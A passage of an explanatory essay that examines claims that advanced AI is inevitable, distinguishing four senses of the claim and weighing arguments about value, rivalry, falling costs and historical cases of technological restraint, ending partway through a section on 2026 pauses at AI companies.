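# Claims that advanced AI is inevitable, and their effect on resistance to it

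## What it means to call advanced AI inevitable

In May 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed ways to manage the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and then gave two reasons for building it at all. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought stopping it would be risky and difficult because the rewards are so large and the number of builders keeps growing. Stopping it, they wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime, and even that isn't guaranteed to work".

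The founders' text never uses the word "inevitable", but The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* says they believe the emergence of a super-AI is inevitable. This changes the meaning, because the founders' sentence left open the possibility that a surveillance regime could stop it. A reader willing to put up with the surveillance could take that sentence as a rough plan.

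An inevitability claim is a public statement that advanced AI will come whatever people do to prevent it. "Advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, including both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as people, and superintelligence. Speakers define AGI differently. Altman and his co-authors placed superintelligence well beyond AGI without saying where AGI begins.

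### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call advanced AI inevitable can mean at least four things, depending on which preventive actions they have in mind:

- Nothing could prevent it. No action by anyone, alone or together with others, would keep advanced AI from arriving.
- Only unacceptable coercion could prevent it. Some action would work, at a cost in force or lost freedom that people ought not to pay.
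- No single company or country could prevent it. Whoever stops alone merely drops out, though a joint stop might work.
- People could prevent it but will not. An acceptable joint action exists, and those who would have to take it will refuse.

"Nothing could prevent advanced AI" and "people could prevent advanced AI but will not" contradict each other, so they are separate claims rather than degrees of one claim. Distinguishing them matters in practice because each calls for a different response.

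*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the clearest source for the view that nothing could prevent advanced AI. Three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works towards automating human jobs, wrote the essay, which ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their subject is AI that can replace human workers entirely, which is close enough to advanced AI. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, including bans, but the water still reaches the valley floor. On this view, a campaign for a permanent ban is wasted effort, and people can only choose whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about. The founders accept that regulation can cause delay, so they need a separate argument that delay is undesirable, which they give.

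A rebuttal on the Cosmos Institute's blog objects to using this argument to excuse people who speed up a harmful technology on the grounds that the outcome is certain. The objection seems fair, but it leaves open whether advanced AI is inevitable.

OpenAI's 2023 statement fits the view that only unacceptable coercion could prevent advanced AI, though the doubt it expresses about whether even surveillance would work brings it closer to the stricter claim. The sensible response to this view is to ask how much surveillance would be needed, and of whom, and whether something milder would be enough. OpenAI's founders proposed an international authority, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, with power to inspect and restrict any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make such a body workable, and they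 suggested a possible yearly limit on how fast the most advanced AI could improve. They did not address whether an inspectorate strong enough to cap the growth of AI would also be strong enough to halt it. "Unacceptable" is also a value judgement, so two people can agree on every fact about enforcement and still disagree about whether advanced AI is inevitable in this sense.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a version of the claim that no single company or country could prevent advanced AI. He wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Someone persuaded by this should see little point in one company abstaining, but much more in a verifiable agreement that binds its rivals too. Amodei later moved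 some way in that direction. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, though he did not ask for a halt. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally attempting global coordination.

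One response to that proposal illustrates the claim that people could act but will not. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto noted that the heads of several leading AI companies had backed a slowdown, but that President Trump had rejected it and Xi Jinping had dismissed it as a Cold War tactic. "So I guess it ain't happening," he concluded. On this reasoning, a slowdown is still possible but is blocked by particular people in office, who could be persuaded through politics or, where the political system allows it, replaced. The people whose actions Alberto is predicting may also hear his prediction and could act differently because of it.

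This kind of claim can also rest on money instead of politicians. In his January essay, Amodei describes AI as a "glittering prize", worth trillions of dollars a year, which makes it hard for societies to impose any restraint at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from much the same observation, that emerging technologies follow the money, but concludes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable.

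Speakers sometimes mean more than one thing by "inevitable". Within two pages of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, that rivals would continue if anyone stopped, and that the profits make restraint hard. The first claim leaves almost nothing to do, the second is a reason to negotiate with rivals, and the third is a reason to organise against those who profit. A reader who remembers only the word "inevitable" can't tell which of these responses fits.

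### Technological determinism

The idea that nothing could prevent a technology is much older than AI. Technological determinism is the theory that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines what kind of society people have. Historians usually credit the term to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who died in 1929, but the modern argument goes back to Karl Marx's remark in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist.

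In the classic attempt to test the idea, *Do Machines Make History?*, another American economist, Heilbroner (1967), asked whether inventions follow a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a given social order. Claims about AI rely mostly on the first idea. Heilbroner thought inventions do follow a sequence, and he offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Technology advances in small steps, so nobody in 1700 was trying to extract power from the atom. And informed people can say roughly what technology will be capable of decades ahead. He explained the sequence by two constraints, since a society needs both the knowledge and the material skill to build something. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam device in antiquity, but steam power was not practical until metalworkers could cast iron cylinders accurately,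 and even then James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit.

Heilbroner did not claim to have proved any of this, and he qualified it heavily. He acknowledged that some societies pursue invention and others do not, and that rewards and government policy steer the areas in which technology advances. Manufacture with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England, but failed to take hold in either because it lacked official interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He reached a more political conclusion than the word "determinism" suggests, arguing that technology looks like an independent force when technical change runs freely and the institutions for controlling it are still rudimentary. He thought this problem would last until the public had far more control over technology than it had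 in 1967. This account, by determinism's best-known defender, implies that technologies seem unstoppable partly because institutions are weak.

The critics' main answer is that people make technologies, and that social reasons shape how they make them. Summing up a volume of essays by historians, Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that those who look closely at where technologies come from generally find social products, open to democratic control. Two cases in *Technological inevitability* (2008) illustrate this. When railways brought grain to Chicago in bulk, the city's merchants responded with the grain elevator and the futures market, but several other arrangements would have handled the trade about as well. The historian Thomas Hughes found that the same scientific discoveries in electric power allowed many different machines and systems. Critics also object on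 political grounds that if technology moves by itself, citizens have nothing to decide. Dotson (2015) treats this antidemocratic slant of determinism as something scholars have long recognised.

The Chicago merchants could have traded grain differently, and engineers could have built other kinds of power system, but the railways and electric power did arrive. These cases show that people could choose the form of a technology and the institutions around it. They provide less evidence about whether anyone could have refused it altogether, which is what an inevitability claim denies. Both sides may be right at different scales, because people can have plenty of choice over the details of a technology even if its development converges a good deal over a century.

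In *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) apply the criticism to AI. They read 44 texts by and about OpenAI and found in them the old picture of technology as a force that acts by itself. They object that knowing an outcome is inevitable would require knowing every possible choice and course of action, which nobody does. This is a strong objection to the claim that nothing could prevent advanced AI. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that the people in charge will not act, because that requires knowledge of only a few governments.

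### Forecasts, and claims that AI will be good

A claim that advanced AI is inevitable does not include a date, so it differs from a forecast. OpenAI's founders also made a forecast in 2023, when they wrote that within ten years AI might conceivably surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as a large corporation. Someone may expect AGI within three years because nobody is stopping it, yet believe that a law could stop it tomorrow. Someone else may think AGI is certain but two centuries away. Heilbroner had already pointed out that a fixed sequence of inventions yields no timetable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that superintelligence "is arriving", but in the same post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the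 only task is to develop it safely.

Calling advanced AI inevitable is different from calling it good. Barnett and his colleagues argue under separate headings that full automation is inevitable and that it is desirable. Amodei thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable and also that it endangers humanity. Someone who thinks AI is certain to arrive can still think its consequences are undecided. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it.

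The word "inevitable" also appears in a conditional claim that is easy to mistake for the claim that advanced AI is inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a camp of "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society. This claim is about what will happen if people keep building AI, not whether they must keep building it.

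### Fatalism, resignation, resistance and accommodation

Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does can change an outcome. Of the four meanings of "inevitable", only "nothing could prevent it" implies fatalism about the arrival of advanced AI. A voter who thinks her own vote is worthless but that a treaty would work is not a fatalist. A person can also be fatalistic about one thing and not another. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, holds that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what curtails human agency.

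Resignation means giving up opposition to something one still dislikes. The Mechanize founders come close to fatalism about where technology ends up, but they are not resigned to it, because they are glad about it. A person can also be resigned without being a fatalist. For example, a union official may believe that a strike against AI tools could succeed, but drop the idea because she judges that the members cannot afford one.

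Resistance is action to stop, slow or constrain AI, from voting and petitioning to refusing to build or use the systems. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress from Arizona, responded to Wang's warning by demanding that Congress pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Most people who resist presumably think they might succeed, but someone can also refuse to work on a system she is certain others will finish, because she does not want a part in it.

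Accommodation means adjusting one's behaviour to an AI system's expected power, whether or not one approves of it. Determinism can make accommodation look like the only option. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses the view that people must reshape their own behaviour around AI and can at best put up guardrails against its excesses. But people can accommodate AI without holding this view. An illustrator may learn to use an image generator because she expects her clients to insist on it, and spend her evenings campaigning for a law against it. She is both accommodating and resisting, without fatalism or resignation. Resignation can also occur without accommodation, as when a retired teacher stops signing petitions but changes nothing about how he lives. Whether a person accommodates can also depend on how many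 others already have, and the share at which she joins in is called her threshold.

Because these attitudes vary independently, a survey showing that most people expect advanced AI would not show that they have stopped opposing it, and a fall in opposition would not show that talk of inevitability had caused it. Whether the claim is true is also separate from its effect. People might go on opposing advanced AI even if it is inevitable, or the claim might discourage them when they could have prevented it. There are therefore three questions to answer: whether advanced AI is inevitable in any of the four senses, how believing so affects people's willingness to resist it or to accommodate whichever systems prevail, and whether the belief has already had that effect.

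## The case that advanced AI cannot be stopped

The case for inevitability rests on four reasons. Advanced AI would be very valuable to whoever had it. It is becoming cheaper to build, and more groups can attempt it. Governments that distrust one another will not hold back together. And once the ingredients of an invention are available, somebody usually combines them. Amodei made most of this case in a single paragraph of his January 2026 essay. He wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that the technology can almost "emerge spontaneously from the right combination of data and raw computation". He could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any way to enforce a halt.

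These arguments depend on one another, because a government could close the only company able to build a valuable technology, and nobody would have to stop a technology that was cheap but useless.

### The value of advanced AI to whoever has it

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, give the fullest version of the argument from value. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute, efforts to prevent its development fail.
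2. AI that can do any human job offers such advantages. It would raise output in almost every field, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.
3. So efforts to prevent AI of this kind will fail.

In a note to his January essay, Amodei puts the value of all labour at about $60 trillion a year. By his rough estimate, a company that supplied labour at a fifth of what people cost and won a quarter of the market would take in 5% of that, or $3 trillion a year.

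The Mechanize founders defend the first premise, a claim about history, with examples. They argue that Americans could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams supplied the same energy at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but failed to hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

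In the last three cases, the technology already existed when governments tried to contain it. Printers had presses, British factories had the machines, and programmers had the encryption software. The cases are good evidence that a finished AI system would be hard to keep from other people, since anyone who obtains software can copy it. They are much weaker evidence on whether people can prevent a technology from being built. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because each new nuclear power had to build its own, but after 1945 they all knew that it could be done.

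The founders themselves raise human cloning as a hard case for their theory, since nobody has developed it although it seems feasible. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed. In *Technocalvinism*, his rebuttal on the Cosmos Institute's blog, Luke Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because whenever people leave a technology undeveloped, its defenders can say that the advantage was never decisive. That seems a fair objection to how the founders explain the past. It applies less to their prediction about AI, because they have said in advance that AI is decisive, so a lasting ban on it would prove them wrong. However, they give no date by which they would accept that they were wrong.

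The second premise depends on whether the people who build advanced AI will be able to control it, as a government controls where it drops a bomb. The founders do not discuss this. In the November 2026 post that TheWrap quotes, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, the first government to build one would gain nothing it could use. The argument from value would then fail for the most powerful systems, which are the ones people most want to stop. It might still describe how people behave, because a government only has to believe that it could keep control to want such a system, and a company can profit from each system it builds along the way.

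### Falling costs and more builders

Besides the large rewards and the growing number of builders, OpenAI's founders gave two other reasons in 2023 why superintelligence would be hard to stop: the cost of building it falls each year, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". The last reason mostly restates the conclusion. The argument that stopping superintelligence would take a global surveillance regime rests on the falling cost and the growing number of builders. If a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, smaller and smaller groups can reach it. Inspectors who began by watching a few large companies would have to watch universities, then small firms, then perhaps individuals. The founders therefore claim that only a degree of coercion most people would reject could prevent superintelligence, and that even this might not work.

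The argument confuses the cost of repeating an advance, which tends to fall as hardware improves and methods spread, with the cost of making one first, which can rise over the same years. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, notes in his newsletter *Import AI 458* (2026) that companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into the computing facilities that will train future systems. Few organisations can spend that much. Skilled people are scarce too. Drago points out that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars, and reportedly had to add another $500 million when he refused.

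The projects most likely to reach advanced AI first are large, few and conspicuous. OpenAI's founders relied on this when they suggested tracking computing power and energy use. They also wanted to exempt projects below a high threshold of capability from licences and audits, which makes sense only if small projects cannot reach the dangerous level. If costs are falling as they describe, control will become harder, which is a reason to act early. It would be a reason to give up only if costs were falling too fast for anyone to set up an inspectorate in time, and the founders gave no figures on that.

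Clark concludes only that, because companies have committed so much money, "some amount of future progress is already locked in". He does not say how much, or that it will be enough to produce advanced AI, so he is not claiming that advanced AI is inevitable in any of the four senses. Companies could also use the same data centres either to serve customers or for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. TheWrap quotes Wang as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called on all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers, though they may ignore him.

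### Rivalry with China

Amodei's argument from rivalry begins with companies and works outwards:

1. If one company stops, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast.
2. If all the companies in democratic countries stop, authoritarian countries will keep going.
3. Nobody can make the authoritarian countries stop, because the technology is too valuable and no means of enforcement exists.
4. So nobody can stop the technology, or even slow it substantially.

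In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates the risk of falling behind by suggesting that a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. President Trump has used the same reasoning, arguing that slowing AI down would give China the advantage, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*.

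Suppose that two governments each decide whether to build advanced AI or hold back. Each would most like to build it alone. Its second choice is that neither builds, its third that both build, and its last that only the rival builds. Building is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so both build, although both would have preferred that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not change the outcome unless somebody can enforce the promise.

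A government that feared losing control of its own AI would most prefer that neither side build, and would build only if it expected the other to. Two such governments would be in a different game, called a stag hunt, in which both build or both hold back depending on what each expects of the other. Inspections could then sustain an agreement without any threat of punishment, because each side would want to keep its promise as long as the other did.

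This difference matters for a common complaint about Amodei's argument. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for never mentioning the United Nations, and says that Americans have made international law ineffective by treating it as ineffective. That could well be true in a stag hunt, where pessimism about the other side is enough to start a race, but in a prisoner's dilemma more optimism would change nothing. Trump's public position looks closer to the prisoner's dilemma, since TRT Haber reports that he dismissed alarm about AI getting out of control as a sick conspiracy. But leaders who at first only want a technology can later come to fear it.

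Amodei weakens his premise about enforcement by making an exception to it. He thinks democracies could slow authoritarian countries for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the machines that make them, and could use the lead to build AI more carefully. He puts the limit at a few years because China would eventually make its own chips, though in another note to the same essay he says this will take many years. Anthropic, his company, has published two scenarios for 2028 that also depend on chips. Democracies have a commanding lead if American policymakers tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Otherwise, China is close behind.

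If American policy can decide how close China comes, then China's speed depends on what others do. The argument from rivalry therefore gives one country a strong reason not to halt alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a slowdown protected by chip controls. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects that Amodei rules out doing very much by flatly asserting that others will go ahead regardless. The objection has some force, because Amodei explains why China would want to continue but offers no evidence about what it would do if the democracies stopped.

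In his later proposals, Amodei also treats enforcement as something governments could create. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the American government to have the power to block the release of unsafe models. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. He adds that more aggressive rules may be necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponisable nuclear material. By September he was calling for the industry to slow down. These positions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the lack of enforcement is permanent, though they don't show that China would agree.

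### Inventions that several people made independently

Barnett and colleagues also argue from cases in which different people made the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that independent multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

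The founders also compare whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that people find it soon after it becomes possible. They apply the same idea to AI. They estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022 and released it in 2023.

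The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) had made much the same argument in *Convergence*, also comparing invention with biological evolution. He suggested that if history could be run again, the same inventions might appear in a very similar order. He was more careful than the Mechanize founders, because he put the conclusion as a conditional and thought that technology's direction was independent of its inventors only "to a certain extent".

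There is strong evidence that progress seldom depends on a particular inventor. If Hall had given up chemistry, Héroult would still have found the process. Likewise, an AI company that stops alone should expect others to make the same advances, as Amodei says. But no government was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray, so their success doesn't show how inventors fare when governments jointly try to prevent an invention.

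Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups are trying to build advanced AI, and that each has an independent 20% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If one group withdraws, the chance falls only to about 87%. Suppose instead that all ten continue, but a rule binding them all cuts each group's yearly chance to 2%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The many near-simultaneous inventions in history are what one would expect when many people are trying and nobody is restraining them, so they provide little evidence of how far a common restraint could reduce the chance of success.

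The historical record is also less regular than the founders suggest. Drago notes that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the llamas' backs. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer to track the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

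These examples count against the claim that people invent and adopt things soon after they become possible, but they are less reassuring about AI. A society could do without the wheel for centuries if its neighbours did too, whereas AI companies watch one another closely and have plenty of money. Drago also argues that people's choices brought modern AI forward by decades. Google published the research behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret, and donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI without expecting a return. His evidence for the figure is that experts have sharply shortened their forecasts of when AI will match people since 2020. This shows that progress surprised the experts, but not how long it would have taken without those choices.

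### Huang, Hinton and Trump

Some prominent people in the debate do not claim that advanced AI is inevitable. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the leading AI companies. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), he said in September 2026 that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can", despite the warnings of other industry leaders. This is advice about what companies should do, and it would be pointless if nobody could slow down.

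Huang accepts that companies can stop. He told AI companies to withhold any product they are not confident is safe, as Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* reports, and said a company that feels it is losing control should pause, fix the problem and then continue. He added that this requires no new laws, because market forces already push companies to behave responsibly. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees his position harden between August, when he told AI companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control, and September, when he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. The two positions are compatible if each company is to go as fast as it judges safe. Both leave the decision to the companies, so the real dispute with Huang is about who should have the power to stop AI.

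Trump's refusal to slow AI down is a decision that he can reverse, whereas an ordinary observer who says that governments will not act is predicting other people's behaviour. TRT Haber describes his administration as preferring to encourage innovation rather than pass rules that would slow AI. His refusal is evidence for the claim that people could prevent advanced AI but will not, at least while he holds office. His warning about China is closer to the claim that no single country could prevent it. Strictly, though, he is saying that an American slowdown would harm the United States, which could be true even if the slowdown did prevent advanced AI.

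Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel Prize winner, is more worried than either of them. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. But in the autumn of 2026 he warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act before it was too late, as Common Dreams reported in November. The warning implies that Congress can still do something, and that a claim of inevitability that is false in 2026 could become true later.

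Wang's post of 22 November also suggested that the time to act was running out. Giella (2026) recounts in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just claimed that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had yet checked the proof. Wang concluded that what people did over the next year would matter a great deal. His call for the whole industry to leave its "default path" implies that the outcome could be changed, though it is compatible with the idea that no company could change it alone.

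### What follows if someone will build it eventually

Even if the arguments are right that somebody will eventually build advanced AI, it does not follow that nothing can change when it is built, who builds it, or what they build. The Mechanize founders accept that barriers can delay a technology, and they invite engineers to help speed up advanced AI. If a few engineers can do that by joining, its timing depends on how many people work on it, and a law that kept many of them from working on it would slow it down.

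In the example of the ten groups, someone eventually builds advanced AI with or without the rule, but the average wait is just over one year without it and about five and a half years with it. The founders say that their account of history holds only "to a first approximation", and a delay of that length might make little difference over a millennium. For people who need time to test safety methods, negotiate a treaty or retrain for another job, the delay could matter more than whether the technology arrives at all. Amodei defends his own policies on these grounds, describing his proposals for helping workers as ways to buy time while holding that AI will eventually be able to do everything.

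The founders argue against delay because they think full automation would bring medical cures, longer lives and great wealth. Keller criticizes this argument in *Water Above the Ocean*, even though he calls himself a technodeterminist by most people's standards and thinks that how a society produces things explains much of its character. He complains that the founders argue at length that technology determines how societies turn out, but write only a paragraph and a half, without evidence, on why the outcome will be good.

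They also claim that people will develop technologies in roughly the same order and the same way whatever they choose. For example, a person cleaning with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that full automation should beat tools that help human workers. This is a good reason to expect companies to prefer full automation where robots are cheap and the law allows them. But people decide on the taxes, liability rules and licensing that affect which method is cheaper.

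Drago argues that people can at least change the order in which technologies arrive. Nothing requires tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels at first, and governments and investors paid to develop them until they could. He thinks people could do the same for AI that assists workers, but should start now, while ordinary people still earn enough to be an important market. The energy example shows that money and policy can speed up a preferred technology, but not that people can hold back the one it competes with, since they kept burning coal and oil in the meantime.

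The claim that somebody will eventually build advanced AI also rests on an assumption about how the chance of it changes from year to year. If the chance stays at 18% a year, then over enough years it becomes practically certain that somebody will. If it started at 10% and halved every year because governments kept improving their controls, the chance that anyone would ever build it would be only about 19%. Falling costs raise the yearly chance, while better inspection and wider agreement lower it. A permanent halt therefore depends on controls tightening faster than the technology becomes easier to build, and for long enough that the remaining risk stays small.

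## The case that its development can be slowed or stopped

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts described a double standard among people who feared that AI might kill everyone. They had been willing to spend years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but they dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She thought they had rejected a large set of options with little consideration, and that the first guess about whether to try slowing AI down should be a strong "probably", though she did not claim to know that it would work.

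Her definition of slowing down includes reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort away from the work most likely to end badly, and halting some kinds of work until researchers can be confident that they are safe. A halt might be permanent for systems that nobody can make safe. Most of these options are much more limited than a permanent worldwide ban, so they remain available even if such a ban is impossible.

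Her main argument is that people routinely refrain from building technologies. Nobody builds machines that are useless to everyone, and a superintelligence that would destroy its makers would be no more useful. People might still build one by mistake, or because they disagreed about the danger, but there would be no deep economic pressure to do so.

People also hold back from valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though Grace estimates that the disease kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. She guesses that concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering too. Development can be delayed even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939,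 at a time when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

These examples are good evidence that being valuable isn't enough to get a technology developed quickly. They don't fully answer the Mechanize founders' argument, which is about technologies that give their owners a quick and overwhelming advantage over rivals. A strep A vaccine would save lives, but a country wouldn't be defeated in a war for lack of one. Penicillin was also developed quickly once governments wanted it for wounded soldiers, and AI companies already have the money that work on penicillin lacked for a decade after Fleming's discovery.

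Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. They count a halt that cannot last forever as no halt at all, and a rule that would miss some dangerous projects as worthless. By that standard, the rule in the earlier example of ten groups would be worthless, even though it made advanced AI much less likely in any given year.

She also denies that coordination requires a world government. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand because they know it would do them no good, and avoids wearing Victorian clothes in the street because it would look strange. People who want to slow AI could try to change what researchers believe about the danger or what they would be ashamed to work on, as well as the law or the supply of chips. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged to keep nuclear research from circulating so that it would not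 help Germany. But one rich company that doesn't mind disapproval could defeat a norm that everyone else follows, so the norm would probably need some legal enforcement.

Grace addressed the argument from rivalry in a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023). She argued that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI itself. Governments that believed this would be in the stag hunt described earlier, not the prisoner's dilemma, though her point has no effect on a government that doesn't share the fear.

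### Three technologies that people held back

Grace only lists her historical examples. Three are worth examining because they differ in who held back, for how long, and whether anyone cheated.

In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from viruses that cause tumours, might escape from a laboratory. No accident had happened and no law required anyone to stop, but researchers broadly complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment and ruled out a few experiments.

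The pause lasted about seven months and affected a small part of biology. Most of the people involved were academics, few of them had much money at stake, and they meant to resume. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. The episode shows that researchers can pause promising work before anything has gone wrong, but it is weak evidence that they could give it up. The biologists also had a clear use for the time, which was to work out how to contain the organisms.

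Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and nobody has produced a verified human clone since. Many countries ban attempts to make one, though no binding worldwide treaty does. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human cloning and genetic modification, which she thinks would make them more competitive, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back. A man in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

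The restraint on human cloning is strong evidence against the belief that somebody somewhere will always do whatever is technically possible. But few people want a clone, and cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, so holding back has required little sacrifice. The Mechanize founders also make a good point when they reply that a clone would take decades to give anyone an edge, because a government might refuse a benefit that is decades away and still pursue one that is months away. A ban on cloning is also easier to define than a ban on advanced AI, because everyone can recognise a cloned baby, but people disagree about where ordinary AI ends and advanced AI begins.

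The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest of the three to an agreement between military rivals. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which was possible partly because the treaty did not require routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, admitted that the military had been responsible.

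This is the best historical support for Amodei's doubts about enforcement, since an authoritarian government promised to stop and carried on. However, the United States gave up a whole class of weapons before any treaty required it to, and did not go back to them when its officials came to suspect cheating. Grace lists biological weapons with some hesitation, adding that "maybe these just aren't useful". If they add little for a country that already has nuclear weapons, then the United States gave up little, and its restraint is weaker evidence of how governments would treat a technology they think will decide who dominates the world.

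An AI treaty would need the inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. A large data centre is easier to find than an anthrax laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine plant. But inspectors would also have to find out what the computers inside were doing, which they could not tell from the building or its electricity use.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 two of the leading AI companies held back some of their work. OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It had also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The Indian Express links these decisions to security incidents at the company.

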